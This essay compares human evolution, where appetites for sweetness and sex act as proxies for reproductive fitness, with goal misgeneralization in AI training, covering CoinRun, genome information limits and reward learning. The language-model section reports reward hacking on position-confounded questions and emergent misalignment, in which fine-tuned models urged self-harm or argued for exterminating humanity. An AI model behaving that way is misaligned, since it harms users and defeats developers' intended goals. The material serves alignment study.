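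The best-known test of whether modern food makes people eat too much is a trial by Hall and colleagues, which *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* describes. Twenty adults lived in a research ward for 28 days and spent two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two on an unprocessed one. The researchers matched the diets for energy density, sugar, fibre and other nutrients, and let people eat as much as they wanted. People ate 508 kcal a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kg. They lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed diet, as *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes* reports.

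Better taste doesn't seem to explain the difference, since *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* notes that participants found both diets equally pleasant. Eating speed may matter more. *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets* compared two ultra-processed diets, one of which people could eat faster, and found a lasting effect on how much they ate. Other trials have found smaller effects or none. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* summarizes one with 55 overweight people, who lost about 2% of their weight on minimally processed food and 1% on ultra-processed food. *A Critical Review of the Science on “Highly” Processed Food Intake* describes another, with 43 men living at home, in which energy intake did not differ significantly between diets, although the researchers had no objective check on what the men ate.

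These trials support the claim that the same appetite can have different results when the food changes. They lasted weeks and measured food intake and weight, so they can't show an effect on the number of descendants. Someone can gain a few kilograms and still have as many children as they would have had otherwise. Overeating is therefore a good example of what happens when a proxy no longer works well, but it is weak evidence that people leave fewer descendants than they could.

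### Sex without pregnancy

Contraception affects descendants directly. Vasectomy is an especially clear case because it leaves a man able to have sex but almost certainly unable to father a child. *Various dimensions of sexual self‐concept in middle‐aged men after vasectomy* (Schmalbrock, Nöckel and colleagues, 2026) compared 570 vasectomised German men of about 50 with 570 others, matched on education, length of partnership, whether they had children and several other characteristics. In the previous three months, 77.9% of the vasectomised men had been sexually active with a partner at least once a month, against 67.5% of the others. Sex was important to 75.1% of the vasectomised men and 68.6% of the others.

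These figures suggest that desire doesn't fade when sex stops leading to pregnancy. On average, the men had had the operation eight and a half years earlier. The figures don't show that vasectomy increases desire, because men who have more sex have more reason to choose the operation.

Most of them had already had children, and people limited their families by harsher means long before modern contraception. Modern contraception makes it much easier to have sex without having a child, so the number of births now depends more on how many children people want. Selection for a strong desire for children was weaker when wanting sex was usually enough to produce a baby and affection for the baby could then lead parents to raise it.

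People invented sweeteners and contraceptives to get a pleasure without the calories or the pregnancy. England's peppered moths, by contrast, had no part in producing the soot that darkened their surroundings. An agent that pursues a proxy and can alter its surroundings will tend to look for easier ways of getting the proxy, and some of these will leave out whatever the proxy used to bring with it. This is the best reason to expect the behavioural gap to widen as abilities grow. It would also apply to a capable AI with a flawed goal, because the AI could change its surroundings itself.

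The changed environment can't explain why people wanted sweetness and sex instead of descendants. In the example, the animal that seeks energy still does well when the available food changes. Only the animal with a proxy does badly, and it had that proxy before the change. The changed environment therefore explains much of the behavioural gap but none of the motivational gap, so only the prediction of a widening gap in AI depends on it.

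### The coin at the end of the level

The AI counterpart is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system is trained on and those it meets later. Companies finish training their language models on selected sets of tasks, and Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) observe in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that these inevitably differ from the conditions in which people use the models.

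The classic experiments on what can happen when the environment changes after training used networks that play simple video games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CoinRun, a game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent earned 10 points for the coin and nothing for anything else. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the enemies and jumped the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

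The reward had been correct throughout. Running right and fetching the coin had earned the same points in training, just as choosing food by sweetness and choosing it by energy once led to the same meals. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skills in the new levels but used them for something other than getting the coin. A score alone might not reveal this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a standard agent still collected the coin in 59.13% of the altered levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, so most of the coins the standard agent collected were probably just in its path.

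When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for it in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, reports that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level was enough for agents to find coins elsewhere too. In a maze game, however, the proxy persisted through more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the top right corner, then repeated the training with the cheese spread over larger and larger areas around that corner. The agent continued to use location as a guide until the area was quite large, even though the cheese was no longer reliably in the corner itself.

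These remedies worked because the researchers already knew which feature to vary. They moved the coin because they had noticed that it was always on the right. Developers of a more general system would have to think of the feature that might mislead it, or train it on situations varied enough that the feature and the goal did not always occur together. Natural selection could not add foods like diet cola to ancestral meals, so developers have an advantage, but how much it helps depends on how well they can anticipate later conditions.

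Another of the team's experiments looks more like the human case. An agent had to collect keys to open chests, and only opening a chest earned a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent routinely went out of its way to collect keys it could never use. It had come to pursue keys even though they were useful only for opening chests, much as people pursue food and sex, if we count these as means to passing on genes.

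Langosco and colleagues also suggest that training produces proxies because a proxy may depend on features that are simpler for the network to learn, or may be rewarded more often than the real objective. Their example is human concern with food and love. A meal satisfies hunger the same day, while the number of someone's descendants isn't known for decades. They also cite a 2010 finding by Singh and colleagues that an agent with limited experience or computing power often gets more of the true reward if it trains on a proxy. If so, a proxy can be a better objective for a limited learner, as long as conditions stay the same.

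The word "goal" describes how these agents behave, and readers can easily take it to mean more. The researchers say they did not show mesa-optimization, in which a network searches for ways to achieve an objective represented inside it. When they made the end wall of the CoinRun levels passable, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall. But the part that chooses actions made the agent run straight through the wall in all 114 cases where it got that far. The two parts had apparently learned different proxies, so it is hard to say what goal the agent as a whole had.

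### Language models

Researchers have since produced a close equivalent in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes training a model on multiple-choice questions where the correct answer is always option A. Every training example is accurate, but the model learns to favour an answer's position over its content. Its behaviour also changes on material it never trained on.

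Barzdukas and colleagues built such failures deliberately. They first trained a model on transcripts from several imaginary characters, each with its own way of behaving on each kind of task. They then used reinforcement learning on one set of tasks, which favoured whichever character earned the most reward there. Because they had also decided how that character would behave on other tasks, they could choose how the finished model would fail. This closely resembles selection in the ancestral environment, which favoured those who sought sweet food, however badly they would eat in the modern one. The experiment shows how the failure can happen, but not how often it will happen in models that nobody has designed to fail.

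Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training, known as fine-tuning, on computer code with security flaws. When asked about topics unrelated to programming, the model sometimes told users to electrocute themselves or argued for exterminating humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice and other narrow material.

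How strongly it appears depends on the model. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 13 such datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on subjects outside the training data. They scored each model by the share of the possible worsening that occurred, so a rise from 20% to 60% bad answers would score 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Scores stayed near zero when the team fine-tuned on the same prompts with good answers, so the bad answers caused the worsening rather than the prompts. Qwen's score may be so low because the fine-tuning method reached only some parts of its unusual architecture. Ministral's high score may partly reflect a loss of ability.

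In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment but found that the size of the effect was highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. They also found that controlling for answer length removed most of the quick recovery that earlier work had reported after a little training on good data.

In emergent misalignment, unlike in CoinRun, the training examples were themselves bad, but they also left open what the model should learn. A model can fit insecure programs by writing insecure code, or by acting in general like someone who would do harm. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) presents evidence for something like the second. It identified a pattern of internal activity, linked to a kind of persona, that existed in the model before fine-tuning. Blocking this pattern during fine-tuning cut broadly misaligned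 answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to the model that had not been fine-tuned raised them to as much as 45.4%. The narrow training seems to have strengthened a disposition left by earlier training. It is less clear whether this resembles a human appetite in new surroundings, since the developers changed the model itself as well as the questions.

### One training run or two

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that the human case does not belong with these experiments. He points out that people learn throughout their lives, from reward and from errors in predicting what they will see and hear. A modern person's brain started afresh and learned from modern experience, and was never trained on the savannah. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore two training runs on different data, and a difference between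 them is not evidence of how one trained system handles new inputs.

In CoinRun, Pope's comparison would be between an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level and another trained from scratch with the coin somewhere else, and we would expect the two to behave differently. Pope concludes that human evolution gives no reason to expect extreme misgeneralization when an AI goes from training to use.

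Pope is right about much of what people want. A fondness for a particular brand of ice cream has to come from eating it, and no ancestor could have had it. But ancestral and modern humans share a genome, and so share whatever likings are innate. A modern child is more like a new CoinRun agent that trains on the altered levels while the points still come from reaching the right-hand wall. Starting afresh doesn't help that agent, because its reward is out of date, whereas a new agent that earned points for the coin would learn to fetch it wherever it lay. Pope's objection therefore weakens the comparison between selection and gradient descent, but it has less force if selection is compared to developers who write a reward function and leave it unchanged while conditions change.

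Adults who encounter something new in mid-life offer a partial test, because their brains have already done most of their learning. Someone who first takes an opioid at 45, for back pain, can become dependent on it. The volunteers in Hall's trial were 31 on average, and their eating changed within weeks when they switched diets, though they found both kinds of food familiar. The vasectomised men had the operation at 42 on average. None of these mismatches required a new generation to grow up in the new conditions.

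But these adults were still learning, unlike an agent whose weights stay fixed during the test. A first dose of an opioid is a new input to an existing brain, but the craving that follows is at least partly learned. The vasectomised men had nothing to unlearn, because sex was as pleasant as before. These people fall between Pope's two categories because each is a single learner who keeps learning in a new environment under old rewards.

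Many AI systems can also keep learning after their original training. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models that were already public, and a short course of training on a narrow subject changed most of them well beyond that subject. Further learning can also help. In the follow-up to the CoinRun work, one agent kept learning in the altered levels without any information about reward. *CoinRun* reports that this agent went back for the coin where the standard agent stayed stuck at the end. The effect of later training on a system's goals depends on what the training contains. Developers can correct a reward function before the next round of training, but nobody could revise what the men in the vasectomy study found rewarding, although they kept learning too.

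## How little about goals a genome can carry

Humans wanted sweetness and sex before modern foods and contraceptives weakened the link between those desires and fitness, so the changed environment can't explain why they wanted these things rather than descendants. One answer is that evolution had no way to give them the goal of having descendants. Selection shapes the brain only through the genome, which is small and is fixed at conception, long before the brain learns what a descendant is.

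### A compact disc and a brain

The human genome is a string of about 3 billion bases, the chemical letters of DNA. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and each base is one of four kinds, so recording a base takes 2 bits. *Lost in translation* points out that the total is about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes, roughly what an old compact disc holds.

A brain contains far more detail than that. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, counts about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, which makes 100 trillion connections. Recording where one connection leads means picking out one neuron among 100 billion, which takes 37 bits. Listing every connection would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, some 600,000 times what the genome could hold even if every base in it concerned the brain. That list would still leave out how strong each connection is. *Lost in translation*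 uses a much lower estimate of one bit per connection, and the genome is still too small by a factor of about 17,000.

Even a much larger genome couldn't specify every connection in a human brain. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of the human one, and a human with that much DNA would still have too little by a factor of up to 15,000. Zador takes the lungfish as a sign that the human genome could have grown larger, and suspects that staying small has advantages. Very simple animals don't have this problem. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. Its genome has ample room to specify each connection, and the wiring is largely the same in every worm of an inbred strain.

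A mammal's genome is too small to list the connections in its brain, so it contains rules for growing the brain instead. A rule can be much shorter than its result. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" lays out a grid of any size. The shortage of space therefore doesn't obviously rule out a goal, since "have as many descendants as you can" is only seven words long. But those words mean something only to a reader who already knows what descendants are.

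### How much selection can add in a generation

Selection also adds information to the genome slowly. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives a simple estimate, which apparently goes back to the geneticist Motoo Kimura. If a couple have 16 children and two survive to breed, selection keeps one child in eight. Picking one out of eight takes three yes-or-no answers, so each generation can add at most 3 bits of information about which genes work. At that rate, selection could have added less than 100 kilobytes in the 250,000 or so generations since the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split.

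Sex may raise the limit greatly. In "Why have sex?", a chapter of his 2003 textbook on information theory, the physicist David MacKay compares populations that shuffle two parents' genes in each child with populations that don't. Each generation, a population without shuffling gains roughly one bit of information, while a population with shuffling can gain on the order of the square root of the genome's size in bits.

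Suppose 100 million places in a genome can each hold a good or a bad version, with even odds. Individuals then have 50 million good versions on average, with a standard deviation of 5,000. If only the better half of the population breeds, the parents have about 4,000 more good versions than average, and so will their children. Sexual reproduction shuffles the parents' versions, which restores nearly the full spread among the children, so selection can do the same again. A population of clones lacks this shuffling, so it soon runs out of differences and has to wait for new mutations. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* applies the same reasoning to harmful mutations. If individuals have *N* of them on average, the better and worse halves of the population differ by about √*N*, so removing the worse half can offset about √*N* new ones in every generation.

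MacKay's result assumes that each good version of a gene adds the same amount to fitness whatever the rest of the genome contains. In reality, a gene's effect often depends on other genes, and many deaths have nothing to do with genes, so 4,000 is far too high.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a limit that doesn't need MacKay's assumption. They measure information by how far selection shifts the odds away from what chance alone would produce. Settling ten particular bases, for example, adds 20 bits. The gain per generation cannot exceed the population size times a measure of how much fitness varies within the population, or twice that if selection acts on both parents. In a population of 10,000 whose members typically differ from the average fitness by 12%, the measure is about 0.01 bits, so the ceiling is about 200 bits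 per generation when selection acts on both parents.

The information a genome actually gains should be well below the ceiling, because some selection only removes new harmful mutations. Hledík and colleagues simulated a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 places in their genomes, where each good version raised fitness by 1%. Selection kept the chance of a good version at any given place at about two-thirds, rather than the half expected without selection. That comes to 0.088 bits per place, or 88 bits for the whole genome. They also found that, for a given amount of fitness variation, selection stores the most information when it acts weakly on many places.

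The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the rate at a handful of bits per generation, which is near the bottom of a wide range. The contrast with gradient descent doesn't depend on the exact figure, because gradient descent adjusts billions of weights after every batch of text, each by its own amount.

### Building a network from a small genome

Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, used artificial networks to study how much ability can get through so small a genome in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). A large network stood for the brain and a much smaller one for the genome. Every neuron in the large network has a label made of binary digits. The small network takes the labels of any two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them, so running it on every pair builds the whole large network.

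The researchers briefly trained the large network on a task, then adjusted the small one to reproduce the resulting weights as closely as it could. They rebuilt the large network from the small one and repeated the process, 500 times for handwritten digits. Finally, they tested a rebuilt network without further training, as one might test a newborn animal.

| Task | Weights in the large network | Compression | Correct at "birth" | Correct after ordinary training |
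|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | about 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. In the second row, the network rebuilt from 613 numbers kept most of the accuracy of the original, which had 636,010. The method did even better on the video game BeamRider, where the rebuilt network played almost as well as the original after about 3,500-fold compression.

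These figures come from an easier problem than evolution's. Shuvaev and colleagues trained both networks with gradient descent and fed what the large network had learned back into the small one. Animals can't do this, because what a parent learns does not enter its genes. The compression was also far less than 600,000-fold. Innate skill did not always help with new tasks. Networks initialized with the ability to read digits were somewhat slower to learn to recognize pictures of clothing than networks that started from random weights, although a genome trained on photographs did help with reading house numbers.

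The result may also not extend to goals. The answer "seven" corresponded to one output neuron, which had the same label in every generation, so the small network could learn which connections should lead to it. A concept that a person learns at school has no fixed label that a genome could use in this way.

### Pointing at a concept the brain has yet to learn

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, described this difficulty in 2022. Suppose someone learns at 15 what a gene is. The pattern of connections that represents the idea in her brain depends on her language, her teachers, what she already knew and a good deal of chance. To make her want to spread her genes, the genome would have to contain a rule that attaches desire to that pattern, but the genome was fixed before she was born. Turner compares this to the trouble researchers have finding where a trained network represents a given idea,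 although researchers can inspect the network.

This is a problem of reference, and it would arise even for a goal that took very few bits to state, but it is connected to the shortage of space. A genome large enough to list every neural connection could in principle build the adult's concepts in advance and attach the desire to them directly. A small genome has to leave the concepts to learning, so it can't specify which connections would attach the desire to them.

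*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a forum post, relies on the same point. It says that genes plainly cannot specify an adult who reliably wants something highly abstract in any environment. The post also explains why the goal would have to be more abstract than making copies of one's DNA. Selection spreads heritable traits, whatever material carries them, so the goal would have to concern something like "people who inherit what makes me the way I am". If selection favoured organisms for making as many DNA molecules as possible, cells would be full of spare copies, which take very few resources to produce.

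The post adds that most people do want roughly that, because they hope for a future with people who resemble them. This is a fair objection to the example of the child without DNA. If the replacement machinery passed on the parents' traits, parents who accepted it would have given up little that selection favors in any general sense. But hoping that a grandchild will look like you is very different from wanting cousins to flourish in proportion to how closely they are related to you.

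### Chicks, siblings and faces

Genes plainly can make an animal want particular things in the world, so the reference problem cannot mean that this is impossible. Rats find the smell of fox urine aversive without having to learn it. Zador describes monkeys that had never seen a face but preferred faces the first time they saw any. Some species of deer mice dig longer and more complicated burrows than others, and young reared by foster mothers of another species still dig as their biological parents do. *Complex computation from developmental priors* also describes newly hatched turtles heading for the sea and human fetuses responding to face-like shapes.

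Genes can set up responses to fox urine and faces without having to link them to a learned concept. Genes build the receptors that detect smells, and a crude arrangement of dark patches is enough to pick out a face. The route from the sense organ to the response can be much the same in every individual.

Imprinting in chicks is a harder case, because a chick needs to follow one particular hen and its genome cannot encode what she looks like. Chicks hatch with a mild preference for anything shaped like a head and neck, and they become attached to a conspicuous moving object that they see in their first days, which in a farmyard is normally their mother. When the zoologist Konrad Lorenz arranged for newly hatched goslings to see him instead, they followed him. The genes specify only a time and a few rough features, which are usually enough to pick out the mother.

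Aversion to incest seems to work similarly. The anthropologist Edvard Westermarck proposed in 1891 that people lose sexual interest in those they lived with closely as small children. Children on Israeli kibbutzim who grew up in the same group rarely married each other, although they were unrelated and nobody forbade it. Some Taiwanese families used to adopt a baby girl and raise her as a future wife for their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and more divorces than couples who met as adults. Some researchers dispute how much of the kibbutz pattern reflects aversion, but on Westermarck's account the genome only has to encode a response to a cue that siblings used to satisfy, not the concept of a sibling. The same response therefore develops between unrelated children who grow up together.

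Genes can attach a motive to something an individual must learn about, provided that a dependable cue picks it out at the right time. Turner's argument has to be about what genes can specify directly, since they can influence much more than that. No comparably dependable cue marks an increase in inclusive fitness, because the result takes decades to arrive, depends on how rivals fared, and includes the children of relatives one may never meet. The available cues include a baby's face, a partner's body and a full stomach, and people do care about those. This is a good explanation of why human motives are proxies for inclusive fitness.

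Humans might have lacked a desire for inclusive fitness even if the genome had unlimited space and could build an adult's understanding of heredity into a newborn. Selection would keep that desire only if people who had it left more descendants than people who simply liked food, sex and children. In ancestral conditions they might well have left fewer, since someone who had to work out how each meal would affect her great-grandchildren could easily get it wrong, and deciding by hunger is quicker. Singh and colleagues' finding that limited learners often earn more of the true reward by pursuing a proxy suggests the same.

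### The same kind of step on a different object

Gradient descent directly changes the weights of the network that will perform the task, with no genome in between. The comparison with evolution would be weak if selection also followed completely different rules, but the rules are alike in one way. Buckman claims that selection follows the gradient of fitness, which is easy to check in a small case.

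Suppose a genome consists of two numbers. Raising the first by one unit adds 3 to fitness, and raising the second by one unit adds 1. A mutation moves each number up or down by one unit, with all four combinations equally likely. The chance that a mutation spreads is one half plus a tenth of the change in fitness.

| First number | Second number | Change in fitness | Chance of spreading |
|---|---|---|---|
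| up | up | +4 | 0.9 |
| up | down | +2 | 0.7 |
| down | up | −2 | 0.3 |
| down | down | −4 | 0.1 |

Averaged over the four mutations, the first number rises by 0.3 and the second by 0.1. These changes are in the same proportion as the slopes, 3 to 1, so the average step is in the direction that increases fitness fastest, just as a gradient descent step is in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. More generally, let *m* be a small random mutation that varies equally in every direction, with variance σ², and let ∇*f* be the list of slopes. If the chance of spreading is ½ + *s*(∇*f* · *m*), where *s* is the strength of selection, then the average step is *s*σ²∇*f*.

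The derivation assumes that mutations are tiny and unbiased, that what counts as fit stays the same, and that each mutation spreads or dies out before the next one appears. Thorough mixing of genes through sex can replace the last assumption. Real selection violates all of these assumptions to some degree. For example, competitors and parasites also evolve, so what counts as fit keeps changing.

Even if the assumptions hold, the two processes agree only in their average direction, so calling them equivalent would be too strong. In practice, gradient descent estimates the slopes from a random sample of training examples, so two weights that matter for the same examples tend to have correlated errors, whereas the two numbers in the model above mutate independently. The length of the step also follows different rules. These details matter in practice, because training methods that differ only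 in how they turn slopes into steps can take very different times to train a network and can arrive at different solutions. Agreement in the average direction is also easy to get, because any method that tries nearby points without a built-in preference for some directions has only the slope to guide it.

The more important difference is that selection changes genomes, while gradient descent changes the weights directly. Selection can therefore reach only brains that some genome would grow, but gradient descent can reach any setting of the weights, including settings that no short set of rules would produce. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that selection can produce whole new ways of building an organism, whereas gradient descent fills in the numbers of an architecture that engineers have already chosen.

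AI training has no counterpart to the genome bottleneck if selection corresponds to gradient descent, or if the weights correspond to the genome and a model's work on a long task corresponds to a lifetime. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 810 gigabytes, about a thousand times as much as the human genome's 750 megabytes. If selection instead corresponds to the developers' work, there can be a similar bottleneck, because the counterpart of the genome is then the training code and the reward function, which can easily be smaller than 750 megabytes. But developers also choose the training data, which may run to trillions of words, whereas evolution did not determine what a child would hear.

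### Two opposite lessons from the missing bottleneck

Yudkowsky predicted in 2022 that critics would use the bottleneck to dismiss the human case, and some have. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that there may be no genome of reasonable size that makes every adult care only about fitness, although some possible brains certainly would. If so, selection had no such genome to find, and its failure is very little evidence about what happens when developers train the "brain" itself. The matching failure in AI would be a network that ended up with the wrong goal after developers tried to instil the right one by choosing only its architecture and training settings, which nobody is trying to do.

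Language models also seem not to have the reference problem, or at least to have a much milder one. Humans existed for some 200,000 years before anyone had the concept of inclusive fitness. A language model learns what people mean by honesty, harm and consent from its training text, usually before companies begin to train its conduct, so whatever they reward can attach to concepts the model already has.

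Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system can have a concept without caring about what it refers to. They argue in their supplement that an AI can learn to predict friendly people without becoming friendly, just as it can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. This is surely possible, but it doesn't address the narrower point that a genome could not have attached a desire to the concept even in favourable circumstances, while training perhaps can.

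Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that the genome's limited capacity helped produce human friendship and honesty. Human ancestors did better when others took them for good friends. Genes can fairly simply make someone a good friend, but faking friendship requires a guide to when faking is safe, and a handful of genes could not contain a complete one. Selection therefore produced real friendship in many people, and real honesty for the same reason. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it depends less on the simple solution. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that it retains some bias towards simplicity, but they conclude that even an AI trained in a perfect copy of ancestral life would probably not end up with human friendship.

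The closest thing to experimental evidence comes from Shuvaev and colleagues, who trained a simulated cheetah with forward speed as its reward. Networks that started from random weights often found bizarre ways to move, such as tumbling on the head or gliding upside down. Networks generated from a genome only 4.9 times smaller than the network ran normally. They also adapted much faster when the researchers raised gravity by half, since the others first had to unlearn their odd gaits. The small genome does seem to have favoured simpler solutions that coped better with change. However, the experiment compared gaits rather than goals, and even the tumbling cheetahs earned their reward by moving forward.

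The argument about friendship has two weaknesses. First, lions routinely kill other lions' cubs, as a note in the supplement mentions, and a lion's genome is about as small as a human's. A small genome clearly doesn't produce kindness by itself, so most of the explanation must lie in how early humans lived together. Second, people learn. Over the years, a child's brain can work out when lying is safe, which is the sort of guide that would not fit in the genes. Many people still remain fairly honest, and the small genome can explain that only through what it makes them find rewarding as they learn.

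Yudkowsky and Soares agree with their critics that gradient descent can reach a much larger range of minds than natural selection could. The critics emphasize that this range includes an AI with the intended goal, and Yudkowsky and Soares that it also includes a great many others that would behave identically in training. Neither point establishes which of these minds training will find. That depends on the data, the reward and which solutions gradient descent reaches most easily, and experiments on actual networks are a better guide to those than the size of the human genome.

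The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal even though gradient descent set every one of its weights directly, so a trained system can acquire the wrong goal without a genomic bottleneck. The lack of a genome in AI training therefore weakens only Yudkowsky's forecast. If humans lack a desire for fitness partly because no genome could have supplied one, then the one observed case, humans, comes from a process with a limit that gradient descent does not have.

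### Narrow channels in AI training

Although gradient descent adjusts every weight, the information about what developers want can still be scarce. In reinforcement learning, a model may write thousands of words to solve a problem and then receive a single mark, right or wrong. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and the philosopher Toby Ord both noted in 2025 that each such episode provides few bits. A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, and only if both results were equally likely beforehand. When a model succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average mark carries about 0.08 bits, because failure is the expected result.

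Training a model to imitate text provides much more information. If the model chooses each word or word fragment from a vocabulary of 100,000, each one can carry up to about 17 bits. A long answer contains thousands of these words and fragments, though most are fairly predictable and carry much less.

The amounts of information look similar in reinforcement learning and natural selection. If a developer samples eight answers and rewards the best, the choice provides at most 3 bits, the same as when two children out of 16 survive. A million right-or-wrong episodes provide at most 125 kilobytes, which is close to the lower estimate of the information selection has added since the human and chimpanzee lineages split.

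But the genome has to build a brain as well as give it motives, whereas the rewards in reinforcement learning act on a network that already has concepts and many ways of behaving. A few bits can be enough to choose among those behaviors. In the work on emergent misalignment, for example, a small amount of narrow fine-tuning strengthened a persona that the model already had. It is useful that a little training can have a large effect when the training selects what the developers intended. But when two dispositions earn the same reward, as they did in CoinRun, a channel that carries more information helps only if it includes examples that separate them.

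Written specifications also carry little information. Anthropic and OpenAI have published long documents that describe how their models should behave, and use such documents in training. A text of 30,000 words takes up about 180 kilobytes, roughly a four-thousandth of the human genome, but it can mention honesty, consent or the interests of future generations and rely on concepts the model has already learned. A genome cannot do this, because a fertilized egg contains nothing that could interpret such references.

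But the text affects the model's motives only indirectly. Developers typically use it to write example answers, or give it to another model that scores answers against it. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to match the examples or raise the scores. The trained model's goals therefore depend on what those examples and scores reward, which may differ from what the text prescribes.

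## Learning from reward within one lifetime

Over the years, people learn to want things like winning at chess or owning a particular pair of shoes, largely from what they find pleasant or unpleasant. Genes can't specify these wants directly, but they can influence what people learn to want by making sugar pleasant and burns painful.

Psychologists call anything with a built-in effect of this kind a primary reward. A sight or sound that regularly comes before a primary reward becomes, through experience, a secondary reward. For example, the rustle of a wrapper cheers up a child who has eaten what was inside. In reinforcement learning, the reward function corresponds to primary reward, and the learner's predictions of future reward correspond to secondary reward.

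What people want can diverge from fitness at two stages. First, genes may make something rewarding that doesn't help spread them, as the liking for diet cola shows. Second, a person may come to want something other than what would give them the most reward. A novelist who gives up sleep and company for years to finish a book, and doesn't expect to enjoy any of it, may be an example.

Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, argue that learning improves an animal's behaviour only if the animal has an inborn way of judging how its actions affect its reproductive success, such as pain when something damages its body. They think this way of judging has to evolve together with the behaviour it judges. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, had built a simulation in which both could evolve. Each creature inherited two small neural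 networks, one that chose actions and one that rated the creature's situation. The first network learned to repeat actions that led to better ratings. Ackley and Littman did not specify what the second network should rate highly, but creatures with harmful preferences tended to die young. Populations that both learned and evolved were more likely to survive to the end of the simulation than populations that did only one.

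### The best reward for a limited learner

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which reward function would serve a given learner best. They chose a learner, a range of environments and a measure of fitness, then tried thousands of reward functions and looked for the one with the highest average fitness. In symbols, the best reward function is

*r*\* = the *r* that maximizes E[*F*(*h*)]

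where *h* is the history of a whole life in which the learner uses reward function *r*, *F*(*h*) is the fitness it achieves in that life, and E means the average over environments and chance events. One of the candidates simply pays out fitness as reward, so the best candidate can't do worse than that. The interesting result is how much better it can do.

In one of their experiments, an agent lives for 75,000 time steps on a grid of 36 squares, which walls divide into four rooms. Throughout each life, one corner always has food and another always has water, but which corners these are varies between lives. The agent is hungry again one step after eating. After it drinks, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Fitness increases by one for each step on which the agent isn't hungry. Drinking doesn't directly add to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat.

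The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, which could depend only on hunger and thirst. This was the best:

| State of the agent | Reward |
|---|---|
| Fed, thirsty | 1.0 |
| Fed, not thirsty | 0.5 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | −0.01 |
| Hungry, thirsty | −0.05 |

The agent spends most of its life hungry, so the difference between the last two rows matters most. This difference is a penalty of 0.04 for being thirsty. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included a penalty for thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because agents penalized too heavily for thirst avoided it but ate too seldom.

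The penalty for thirst helps because the agent learns slowly. The agent estimates the value of each action in each situation, and after every step it moves the estimate a little towards the reward just received plus 0.99 times the best estimate for the next situation. Suppose all estimates start at zero, each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way, and a meal is worth 1. The first meal raises the estimate for eating to 0.1. The next time the agent approaches food, the estimate for the step before eating rises to about 0.01. The time after that, the estimate for the step two before eating rises to about 0.001. Drinking may come many steps before a meal, so the agent needs a long time to discover that drinking leads to meals. The penalty gives it a reason to drink immediately.

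In a later study, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues found a much larger gap between reward and fitness. A simulated bird lives for 10,000 steps among three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The bird can't see a worm until it reaches it. The bird builds a model of the world from experience and always follows the best plan according to the model, but the model doesn't record which corridors the bird has just checked.

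| What the bird finds rewarding | Worms eaten in a lifetime |
|---|---|
| Mostly new actions, and also worms | 408.7 |
| Nothing, so it moves at random | 60.5 |
| Worms only | 1.1 |

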